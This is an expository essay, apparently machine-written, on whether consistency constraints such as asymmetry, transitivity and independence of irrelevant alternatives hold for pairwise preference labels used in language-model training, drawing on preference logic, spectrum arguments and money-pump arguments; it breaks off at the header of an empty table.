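# Which logical consistency constraints hold for pairwise preference judgments

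## What a preference judgment reports and what the constraints require

A pairwise preference judgment is a recorded answer to the question of which of two options is better, or which one someone prefers. Economists and psychologists collect such judgments to study choice. Philosophers have examined their structure since Aristotle's *Topics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright proposed the first complete systems of preference logic in 1957 and 1963. Developers of language models now also use these judgments heavily. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes an item of its data as a prompt, two different responses to it, and a binary label for the better response.

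Some methods use logical consistency to check, correct or even generate preference labels. The usual constraints are that preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A, that verdicts may not form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that adding a third option may not change the verdict on a pair. Such rules are sound for claims that are true or false, but whether they are sound for preferences depends on what a preference judgment reports.

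One request in Alpaca, a public dataset of requests and model responses, is to design a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A says that a puzzle is attached. Response B explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 by 9 grid and begins describing how to fill them in. The judge has to mark as True or False the claim that Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,048 such comparisons from Alpaca, and another 5,000 for training an assistant, without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that a pretrained language model can predict well from one another and that also pass a consistency check. For comparisons, the only rule is "A>B contradicts B>A". For school mathematics problems, the rule is that two different answers cannot both be correct.

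The mathematical rule clearly holds, at least when a problem has a single answer. The rule for comparisons looks like the same kind of rule, and it is under some interpretations of the sudoku label.

### Four targets of a label

A label can have four different targets, and the same click on the same button may serve for any of them.

A preference judgment may report which option is better by a given standard. For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer and compared two anonymous responses. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency and politeness only when the responses otherwise tied. An annotator who picks the incorrect response under these rules has made a mistake, regardless of her own tastes.

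A label may instead report what someone actually prefers. Wen and colleagues built an artificial case in which a person likes poems about the sun and so prefers, in every pair, the poem that contains the word "sun". No general standard of poetic quality would yield those labels, but the person is not wrong about anything. As Wen and colleagues expected, their method did no better than guessing on this set. Users who compare two answers to their own prompts are a more natural case. Cai and Li regard them as the best experts on those answers, though nobody controls the quality of their clicks.

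What a person would prefer on reflection can differ from both. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Suppose someone asks for comments on a business plan and picks the answer that praises it over the answer that finds a mistake in the cash flow. Her pick correctly reports what she prefers now, but probably not what she would prefer after checking the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out anyone's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones and her circumstances.

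Wen and colleagues took the majority of four human labels as the correct one for their Alpaca test set. A majority preference can be cyclic even when each person's ranking is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the standard example, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785. Three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

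The targets are easy to confuse. The sudoku claim is about a standard, a crowdworker may well answer it by her own liking, and the majority vote turns four such answers into a fact about a group. Logicians use one notation for all of these targets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that impersonal betterness and personal preference do not seem to differ in their logical structure. That remark is harmless if it is only about notation, but Condorcet's voters already give some reason to doubt that every target obeys the same rules.

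### Ties, gaps and cycles

Preference logic writes A ≻ B for strict preference (A is better than B), A ∼ B for indifference (the two are equally good) and A ≽ B for weak preference (A is at least as good as B). It usually takes weak preference as basic and derives the other two:

- A ≻ B if and only if A ≽ B and not B ≽ A
- A ∼ B if and only if A ≽ B and B ≽ A

In the remaining case, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, so the options are incomparable for the judge. This differs from a tie because a small improvement to either option breaks a tie, but the judge may still be unable to rank incomparable options after such an improvement.

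Completeness rules out this last case by requiring that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair. Sometimes people violate it because they need a little more information or thought to reach a definite preference. Sometimes a person could settle the comparison either way, and nothing about her yet determines which. Other comparisons may be impossible to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

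Annotation forms treat these cases differently. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* has a "Tie" option and a separate "Both bad / cannot judge" option, but the latter combines pairs of wrong responses with pairs that nobody could judge reliably. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators could choose only "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2". Their labels are complete and free of ties because the form allows nothing else, so the completeness is not evidence about the annotators' preferences.

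Even an explicit tie needs interpretation. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, a user may declare a draw, and rating systems then treat the models as equally able, as in chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption with four rating systems and three datasets. Ratings that ignored draws predicted later comparisons better, by a relative 1 to 3 per cent, and the difficulty and subjectivity of the query predicted draws better than the closeness of the two models' ratings did. A draw is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good, though it may still accurately report that the user found the two answers equally good.

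Transitivity in its full form says that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Its parts, transitivity of indifference and transitivity of strict preference, can fail separately. A taster with 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last, may be indifferent between neighbouring cups because she cannot tell them apart, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Her indifference is then not transitive, but her strict preference may be. Suppose she strictly prefers one cup to another exactly when its value to her is higher by more than some threshold δ. If A beats B by more than δ, and B beats C by more than δ, then A beats C by more than 2δ, so she also strictly prefers A to C.

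Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity because it forbids only a series of strict preferences that leads back to its start. The verdicts A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ∼ C break transitivity without forming a cycle. If ties and gaps are not allowed, however, the two constraints are equivalent for strict verdicts. A judge who prefers A to B and B to C must then choose between A and C, and choosing C creates a cycle. A forced-choice format therefore turns some harmless near-ties into cycles.

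How demanding the requirement is depends on the number of options. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of forced verdicts, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a judge who tosses a coin avoids a cycle three times in four. With five options there are ten pairs, 1,024 patterns and only 120 rankings, and the coin succeeds in about 12 per cent of cases. This matters for reading scores such as the one in Liu, Guo and colleagues' *Aligning with Logic* (2024), which is the share of sampled subsets of a given size that contain no cycle. (Liu and colleagues put the number of patterns for K options at 2 to the power K. That cannot be right, since for four options it would give 16 patterns, fewer than the 24 rankings.)

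### Asymmetry and antisymmetry

Asymmetry means that A ≻ B excludes B ≻ A. It follows from the definitions above, because A ≻ B requires that B ≽ A be false, while B ≻ A requires that it be true. It is also acyclicity applied to the shortest cycle, from A to B and back.

Antisymmetry, which is easily confused with asymmetry, requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, then A and B are the same item. Numbers satisfy this, since x ≥ y and y ≥ x imply x = y. Preferences can violate it. If two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem are two and three lines long, each is at least as good as the other by the standard of correctness, but they are still different solutions. Antisymmetry fails whenever two different options tie, so imposing it on preferences bans ties. When machine-learning papers require antisymmetry, the intended property is often asymmetry or swap consistency, which means that the verdict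 favors the same option whichever option comes first.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, test what they call asymmetry by giving a model each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same option. Liu and colleagues call nearly the same test commutativity. Both tests examine a procedure for getting verdicts, whereas asymmetry is a property of the relation that the verdicts are supposed to report. A judge whose position bias makes her always pick whichever option is shown first fails both tests on every pair. Her picks violate asymmetry if they are all recorded as strict preferences, but one could equally well conclude that she had no strict preferences.

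For verdicts that vary from one occasion to the next, the natural counterpart of asymmetry is an equation between probabilities:

P(A over B) + P(B over A) = 1

Within a single presentation with two buttons, P(A over B) and P(B over A) trivially sum to 1, since the judge must press one button. The sum can differ from 1 when the two probabilities come from different presentations. If a judge has no view about a pair and picks the first option 70 per cent of the time, P(A over B) is 0.7 when measured with A first, and P(B over A) is 0.7 when measured with B first, so the sum is 1.4. Adding a tie button lowers the sum. If the judge declares a tie 20 per cent of the time, the two probabilities sum to only 0.8 within a single presentation, and they sum to 1 only after someone has decided how to divide the ties.

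### Three conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

The rule that a third option must not change the judgment between two others is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). At least three conditions share this name, and an argument for one seldom supports the others.

Amartya Sen's property α requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu, the set of available options, still chooses it when other options are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a violation with a dinner guest, Erna. She would take the apple if the basket also held an orange, but when the apple is the only fruit left, she politely takes nothing.

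The psychologist Duncan Luce's condition concerns probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it in the form of odds: the odds of choosing a against b are the same from every menu that contains both. Say that someone chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time when only those two are available, and that a new option C then attracts half of all choices. Luce's condition requires the remaining half to split 30 to 20. A split of 35 to 15 violates it even though A stays ahead of B. If every option also has some chance of beating every other in a pair, the condition is equivalent to the existence of a score α for each option such that

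P(a from menu M) = e^α(a) / (sum of e^α(b) over all b in M)

When the menu has only two options, the log-odds of a over b equal α(a) − α(b). This is the Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn pairwise labels into scores. Fitting it assumes the probability equation above and, because the scores are numbers, a form of transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, each more than half the time, then a must beat c more than half the time.

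Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect Sen's condition to Luce's by proving that choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when two things hold. The options with any chance of being chosen must be the best ones on the menu according to some consistent preference, and the random choice among those options must follow the ordinary rule for conditional probability. If a noisy judge has some chance of picking any option on any menu, the first requirement is always met, and the axiom constrains only the odds of choosing one option over another.

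Kenneth Arrow's condition constrains a rule for combining several people's rankings into a group ranking, and does not involve menus or odds. It requires the group's ranking of a pair to depend only on how the members rank that pair. For example, Condorcet's voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, while three others rank BAC, CAB and BCA. In both groups the first voter puts A above C and the other two put C above A. Arrow's condition therefore requires the same group ranking of A and C in both cases, even though the voters place B differently. The available options are the same in both cases, and only the members' preferences change. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the condition because it counts only the votes on the pair in question, but it still produces a cycle for Condorcet's voters.

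Arrow himself made the two conditions easier to confuse. To motivate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after polling. The most natural reading is that the set of options shrinks while everyone's preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently fails to motivate his condition, though scholars disagree about whether Arrow confused the two. In machine learning, Zhao and colleagues add another variant, which requires that a model's complete ranking of some options keep its order when new options are added. They count this among five "self-evident" criteria, along with asymmetry and transitivity. They tested it on multiple-choice exam questions, which have correct answers, and acknowledge that preferential ranking can also concern cases with no absolute right or wrong.

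### The comparison with truth

A consistency check is easy to justify for claims that are true or false. If a judge marks both a claim and its negation as true, at least one mark is wrong, whoever the judge is. We can know this without knowing whether the claim is true.

"A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are contraries, which means they cannot both be true but can both be false, as when A and B are tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes contraries from contradictories, of which exactly one is true. The contradictory, or negation, of "A is better than B" is "A is not better than B", which is true if B is better, if the two are tied, or if they are incomparable.

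Wen and colleagues correctly state their rule as a ban on marking both comparisons True. But in a small appendix example, they infer that the two labels must differ, which also bans marking both False and so rules out ties. Liu and colleagues allow only two verdicts from the start, so denying a preference for A amounts to asserting a preference for B.

Aristotle's law of non-contradiction also applies only when the time and the respect are the same: the same thing cannot then both hold and not hold of the same subject. Preference labels often specify neither. A person who prefers A on Monday and B on Friday may have reported accurately on both days. The sudoku claim involves two respects, helpfulness and harmlessness. If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, a judge who weighs these qualities differently on two occasions has not contradicted herself about either.

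Cycles are even further from contradiction. The sentences "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" conflict only given the additional premise that "better than" is transitive. Transitivity is part of the meaning of "taller than" but not of "beats" in rock, paper, scissors. If the target is a standard that gives each option a single score, "better than" is transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. For the other targets, transitivity needs a different justification. Erna's choices from the two menus also conflict only given an additional premise, namely that taking an apple is the same act whether or not it is the last fruit in the basket.

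Negation explains why a statement and its denial cannot both be true, and philosophers have looked for a comparable basis for the constraints on preference. Donald Davidson looked to the meaning of "preferred to". He compared it with "longer than" and held that we must strive to interpret both as transitive, so a circle of verdicts would call for reinterpretation before anyone accepted it as a report of preferences. Other philosophers argue that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for every exchange she prefers, can pay thirty cents and end up with the stamp she started with. That is a reason not to have such preferences, but it does not make a report of them false.

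There may also be a stable order that error hides. In keeping with this view, Liu and colleagues estimate a ranking from inconsistent comparisons and then generate new comparisons that agree with it. The constraints would then hold for the underlying order, not the raw verdicts, and whether such an order exists would be partly an empirical question. Alternatively, there may be no general guarantee that the constraints hold. Some authors cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, influenced by the context and wording of the question. If they are right, each constraint needs its own justification for each kind of judgment, and for some kinds there may be none.

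## The view that the constraints follow from the meaning of "better"

"Better than" is the comparative of "good", as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall", and comparatives seem to be asymmetric and transitive whichever adjective they come from. This would justify both constraints for every judgment about which option is better. The philosopher John Broome has defended this argument since the early 1990s, notably in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He holds that the logic of the word "better" makes betterness transitive, so nobody needs to study particular goods to find this out.

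Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, support this view with facts about usage. It sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. The same inference works even with an unfamiliar adjective. If someone invents the word "glof" and truthfully reports that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, a listener can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. Asymmetry is part of the same logic, because "better than" is related to "at least as good as" in the way strict preference is related to weak preference.

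Some comparatives appear to violate transitivity. With some effort, one can use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues answer that this use does not come from combining the ordinary meanings of "more" and "westerly", so it is not a real comparative. This is a fair answer, but it means that grammatical form alone does not guarantee transitivity. One still has to ask whether people who use the phrase are comparing amounts of something.

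If the constraints follow from the meaning of "better", and sudoku response A is labeled more helpful than B, B than C, and C than A, then at least one of those labels is false. This holds only if the words keep the same meaning throughout, and the meaning of "good" shifts easily with context. A judge who has beginners in mind for one pair of responses and experienced solvers for the next may produce a cycle of three true labels.

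### A circle of pains

The philosophers Stuart Rachels (1998) and Larry Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, challenge transitivity with series of outcomes that change in small steps. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents one of Rachels's examples as 26 lives of equal length, labelled A to Z. Life A contains a year of excruciating agony. Each later life contains slightly milder pain for twice as long, until Z contains more than 33 million years of something like a hangnail. Put the agony at 100 on an invented scale of intensity, and lower it by 3.8 points at each step:

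| Life | Years of pain | Intensity | Years × intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 96.2 | 192.4 |
| C | 4 | 92.4 | 369.6 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Y | 16,777,216 | 8.8 | about 148 million |
| Z | 33,554,432 | 5 | about 168 million |

A seems better than B, since two years of almost the same agony are worse than one. For the same reason B seems better than C, and so on down to Y and Z. Yet to many people Z seems better than A, because a hangnail, however long it lasts, seems less bad than a year of torture. If all 26 judgments are correct, the relation "better than" is cyclic.

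Temkin has put two questions of this kind to lecture audiences totalling thousands of people. He estimates that over 95 per cent prefer a pain to a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. About as many prefer a very long life with sixteen mosquito bites a month to one with fifteen bites a month and two years of torture. These polls were informal. The first question also did not specify how intense the pains were, so the audiences endorsed a general rule rather than judging 25 separate pairs.

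Temkin explains the pattern by distinguishing two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome then has something like a score, and transitivity and the irrelevance of third options follow. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. It seems right to multiply intensity by duration when comparing A with B, but most people refuse to do so when comparing A with Z, because agony wrecks a stretch of life and a hangnail does not. The verdicts can then form a cycle even if each one rests on all the considerations relevant to its own pair.

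Temkin is willing to let Broome use "better" for a relation that is transitive by definition, but he is interested in another sense, in which one thing is better than another if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank it as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on which picture of value is right, and he thinks we cannot settle that from the meanings of words. He once concluded that transitivity is false, but he now holds that transitivity, the rule for neighbouring pains and the verdict on A and Z cannot all be true, and that giving up any of them has deeply implausible results.

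Much ordinary reasoning depends on whether betterness can be cyclic. Temkin describes a buyer with seven cars on her list who compares two, drops the worse one, compares the better one with the next car, and so on until one is left after six comparisons. If betterness can be cyclic, that car may be worse than one she dropped at the start.

### Replies to the spectrum arguments

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox*, raise a mathematical objection, comparing the argument to Zeno's story in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. If each step removed 4 per cent of the remaining distance to an intensity of 5, the first drop would still be 3.8 points, but later drops would shrink and the series would never reach 5. The rule for neighbouring pains could then hold at every step without leading to Z. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*,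 points out that a fixed step size repairs the argument and seems just as plausible. The series in the table has a fixed step size and reaches 5 after 25 steps.

A more serious reply is that the judgments come from a shortcut. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, by Voorhoeve and Binmore, discusses a puzzle by Warren Quinn in which Alice wears a device that passes a continuous electric current through her. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each increase seems worth taking, yet at 1,000 she would return all the money to go back to 0.

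They suggest that Alice treats the pain at neighbouring notches as similar, ignores the difference, and decides by the money. Their example of an employer comparing job applicants, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows how this procedure produces a cycle. Applicant X scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. The employer regards a difference of 1 as negligible, so she ignores intelligence when comparing X with Y and Y with Z, and prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience. X and Z differ noticeably in both respects, so she decides by intelligence, which she considers more important, and prefers Z to X. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, applies the diagnosis to Rachels's and Temkin's case and concludes that the case gives insufficient grounds for accepting a cycle.

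Voorhoeve and Binmore advise Alice to compare each notch with a common baseline and ask what sum would make her indifferent between the two. This gives every notch a number, and the numbers put the notches in a transitive order. Any method that assigns numbers would produce a transitive order, so getting one is no evidence against her original verdicts. The better evidence against them is that the procedure she used to reach them disregards, a thousand times over, something she cares about.

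It is less clear that the neighbouring verdicts in the table depend on this shortcut. Someone who multiplies intensity by duration accounts for the small drop in intensity and still finds B worse than A, C worse than B and so on. She must accept that Z is worse than A, as total utilitarians do, and reject the common intuition about that pair. Broome's warning in *Weighing Lives* against trusting intuitions about very large numbers gives her some support, since nobody can picture 33 million years. Temkin replies that similar arguments work with many people who are all alive at once. Defenders of transitivity can therefore disagree about which judgment in the circle is mistaken.

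Nebel's reply does not require a theory of where the intuitions come from. Add the same amount of ecstasy to every life, say three years, so that A becomes neutral overall. D, with eight years of severe pain and the same ecstasy, is surely bad. If E is worse than D, then E must also be bad, and so on to Z. But the circle makes Z better than A, so anyone who accepts the circle must say that A, which is not bad, is worse than Z, which is bad. Instead of transitivity, the argument assumes only that whatever is worse than something bad is itself bad, which seems even harder to deny. Temkin has questioned the corresponding principle for "hairy", because a head with a bald patch might not count as hairy, yet have enough extra hair elsewhere to be hairier than a head that does. Nebel answers that if the extra hair matters for "hairier", it should matter for "hairy" too, which seems right.

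Broome also deals with considerations that change with the pair by describing the options more finely. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward and merely staying at home are different outcomes, Maurice has four options, and his preferences rank them without a cycle.

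Without limits, this technique can remove any cycle, since one can always distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C". Broome therefore allows a distinction only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other. Filipović argues that such limits are either too permissive or unjustified. Either way, a preference dataset usually identifies an option by its text alone, so a consistency check would count "home" as one item and report a cycle, even though Maurice would have made no mistake on Broome's account.

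The replies, especially Nebel's, make it reasonable to keep transitivity for betterness, but they do not show that every standard for judging answers defines a betterness relation. The employer's rule produced a cycle even though the applicants' scores never changed. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, makes the general point that transitivity can fail even when values are fixed, if they have several dimensions that combine non-additively. An annotation rule can have this form, for example if annotators must judge correctness first and use length or fluency only to break ties. This rule produces no cycles if each answer is simply correct or incorrect. But if annotators can grade correctness finely and treat nearly equal grades as ties, then, like the employer, they can follow the rule perfectly and still produce a cycle. Fixing this requires changing the instructions, because correcting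 the labels would not make the rule transitive.

### Small improvements

Transitivity and asymmetry leave open whether every two options can be ranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem tied either, since a little more pay would not make the legal career better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the general form of this small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named:

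- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- So A is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as B.

The philosopher Martijn Boot notes that Raz called the phenomenon a "failure of transitivity". The phrase can mislead, because "better than" remains transitive and the relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse". That relation holds between A+ and B and between B and A, but not between A+ and A.

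Raz takes the conclusion to mean that the careers are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they can still be compared by a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, differ too much to be equally creative, but she thinks their creativity can still be compared. Parity also offers a way out of the spectrum arguments. If two neighbours in the series are on a par, the chain of "better than" breaks there and no circle results. Chang recommends this solution in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, partly because it preserves the thought that a large gain in quantity can compensate for a small loss of quality.

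Broome rejects both descriptions and attributes such cases to vagueness. In his view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. He relies on a "collapsing principle", under which A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A but not false that A is better than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples have made this argument less convincing, although other defences of the vagueness view remain. Dorr and colleagues go furthest towards a complete ranking. They argue that it is also part of the logic of comparatives that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one must be at least as good as the other.

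### Forced choices

Let A+ be a legal career that pays slightly more than A, and let B be the musical career, which is incomparable with both. Then A+ is better than A, and no other betterness relation holds among the three. The relation is a partial order, and it contains no cycle.

Now a judge has to pick a winner in every pair. She correctly picks A+ over A. For each of the other two pairs she can go either way, which gives four possibilities:

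| A or B? | A+ or B? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | A+, then A, then B |
| B | B | B, then A+, then A |
| B | A+ | A+, then B, then A |
| A | B | a cycle |

If she settles the difficult pairs by tossing a coin, her judgments form a cycle one time in four. The same is true of a judge who tosses a coin for all three pairs, so the frequency of cycles would not distinguish a well-informed judge from one who knows nothing about the options. The frequencies differ somewhat in larger sets. With four successively better versions of the legal career and one musical career, the well-informed judge avoids cycles in 5 of 16 cases, or about 31 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the judge who always tosses a coin.

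Removing the cycle can do more harm than leaving it in. Reversing any one of the three verdicts restores transitivity, so a program that picked one at random would reverse the only true one, that A+ is better than A, a third of the time. Reversing either of the others still leaves B ranked against the legal careers with no basis in fact. The problem can also arise with only two options. If the judge is shown A and B twice and picks a different one each time, her labels violate asymmetry. Letting her answer "cannot compare" would have prevented these problems.

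Whether the judge has made a mistake depends on who is right about comparability. If B is incomparable or on a par with both legal careers, neither of her difficult picks selected a worse option. If Dorr and colleagues are right, at least one of them did. Either B is better than A, and she was wrong to pick A, or A is at least as good as B, so A+ is better than B and she was wrong to pick B. We can't tell from the cycle which pick was wrong, and if the comparison is vague, there may be no fact about which it was.

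### Preferring the worse option

All these arguments concern which option is better, and people sometimes prefer what they consider worse. A reader may admit that a careful explanation is the better answer and still prefer the funny one. Her report of that preference is accurate, and nothing in the meaning of "better" makes it wrong. Nebel rejects cycles of betterness but accepts that there is decent evidence of nontransitive preferences. Calling such preferences irrational requires a further premise, such as that they expose a person to a money pump.

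The logic of comparatives does apply to some reports of taste. Dorr and colleagues extend it to verbs, including "like at least as much", so "she likes A more than B" should be transitive as long as it refers to one kind of liking at one time. "She would pick A over B" doesn't compare amounts, so this logic doesn't guarantee that it is transitive. The case for requiring transitive answers is therefore stronger when an annotation form asks "Which do you like more?" than when it asks "Which would you pick?", even if most people would answer both the same way.

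## The view that inconsistent preferences are irrational because they can be exploited

The meaning of "better" does not rule out circular preferences. Philosophers who think that rationality rules them out usually rely on the money-pump argument. According to this argument, circular preferences are irrational because a trader can exploit anyone who has them, like the stamp collector who pays thirty cents to get her own stamp back. The argument is about agents, who hold preferences and act on them, so whether it gives anyone a reason to correct preference labels is a separate question.

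### Mr. S and the three jobs

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced the argument with the story of Mr. S, who can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the higher rank outweighs $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

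They argue against these preferences before introducing any trades. In their view, a rational chooser takes an option only if she prefers no other option to it, and whichever job Mr. S takes, he prefers another. The trades illustrate the problem. Mr. S pays the department head $25 to turn the assistant professorship into the associate one and another $25 to turn that into the full one. The department head then remembers that Mr. S would rather be an assistant professor than a full one. Mr. S has lost $50 by this point, and the story ends before the department head names a third price.

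Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts they meant to show that Mr. S pays for something he could have kept for free. Later philosophers made this point the core of the argument.

### A pump with prices

Suppose an agent has A and $100. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to exchange what she has for something she prefers.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Money left |
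|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | $100 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

She has A again and is three dollars poorer. Her preferences have not changed, so the trader can start over, and after 33 rounds she has one dollar left. To get from this story to a verdict of irrationality, one needs four premises:

- Her preferences are strict, and they stay the same throughout.
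- For each preference, there is some price she would pay to get the option she prefers.
- At each offer, she chooses according to her preferences at that moment.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing, and preferences that would force someone to do so are irrational too.

Most people never meet a trader like this one, but the last premise still applies to them, because Gustafsson holds that a person's rationality can't depend on whom she happens to meet. The payment can be tiny, and it need not be money. If she doesn't care about money, losing it isn't irrational, so the trader has to charge her something she does care about.

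*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, disputes the premise about willingness to pay. Someone might prefer A to B, but not enough to pay a dollar for it, and perhaps not enough to make even the smallest possible payment. The trader could instead charge her a small risk of having to pay a dollar, but physical devices cannot produce arbitrarily small risks. Nobody could exploit a cycle of preferences this weak. But the post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent between all three options. The only difference is that she would pick A over B every time when the choice is free.

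### Seeing the trades coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who sees where the trades lead can refuse them. Defenders of the argument cannot reply by assuming that she doesn't know about the later trades, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader without being irrational. For the argument to show that her preferences are irrational, she has to know the whole series in advance.

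She can then use backward induction, predicting her last choice and reasoning back from it to the first. At trade 3 she would swap B for A. Accepting trade 2 would therefore leave her with A and $97, while refusing it would leave her with C and $99, so she would refuse. Trade 1 then means buying C for a dollar, which she is happy to do. She makes only that trade and ends up with something she prefers to what she had.

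The pump in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) defeats this strategy. The trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total, and backward induction leads her to accept all three trades. But to decide about the first offer, she has to predict how she would choose after refusing it, which by her own reasoning would be a mistake. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty points out that even one such mistake could undermine an agent's trust in her future choices.

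Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solve this problem with a decision tree in which every acceptance ends the trading. Gustafsson uses the same tree in his 2022 book. The agent starts with A, and the trader has three offers:

- He will go away for a dollar. If she pays, she keeps A. If she refuses, he makes the next offer.
- He will swap A for B, free of charge. If she accepts, she leaves with B. If she refuses, he makes the last offer.
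- He will swap A for C, also free of charge. If she accepts, she leaves with C. If she refuses, she leaves with A.

She could keep A and all her money by refusing all three offers. But she knows that she would accept C at the end, since she prefers it to A. If she refused B, she would therefore end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. This means that refusing to pay the dollar would leave her with B. She would rather have A and be a dollar poorer, so she pays immediately.

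This reasoning does not depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she could rationally refuse both to pay the dollar and to take B. She would then still be rational when the trader offered C, and she would take it. Refusing B would therefore amount to choosing C over B, which is irrational and contradicts the supposition. So if refusing to pay is rational, she will take B next. But then she would be giving up A minus a dollar to get B, which she likes less, so refusing to pay is irrational too.

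If she will always pay one cent for an option she prefers, however much she has already paid, the trader can extend the tree until his first offer is to go away if she pays him $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, she should accept, even though she could keep A for nothing by refusing about 100 million offers in a row.

Her payment looks sensible because she would otherwise end up with B. Gustafsson agrees, but blames her preferences because they are why she cannot count on keeping A. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares her successive selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act rationally but end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things. Her successive selves have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate.

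Arif Ahmed suggests another way out, which is for her to avoid, whenever possible, options that may lead to a result she would not choose from the full list of available results. "A less a dollar" is such a result, because "A" is also on the list, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof above still applies to her. Ahmed responds that even if the proof shows that she is irrational, she has kept her dollar. Gustafsson finds this irrelevant, because the question is whether her preferences are rational. But the accusation is now that she could keep the dollar only by making an irrational choice, since she no longer loses it.

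### Three pints of ice cream

Dougherty's own money pump doesn't use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A trader offers her three deals. She can trade vanilla and a little money for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. She can accept or refuse each deal independently of the others.

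| Deals accepted | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
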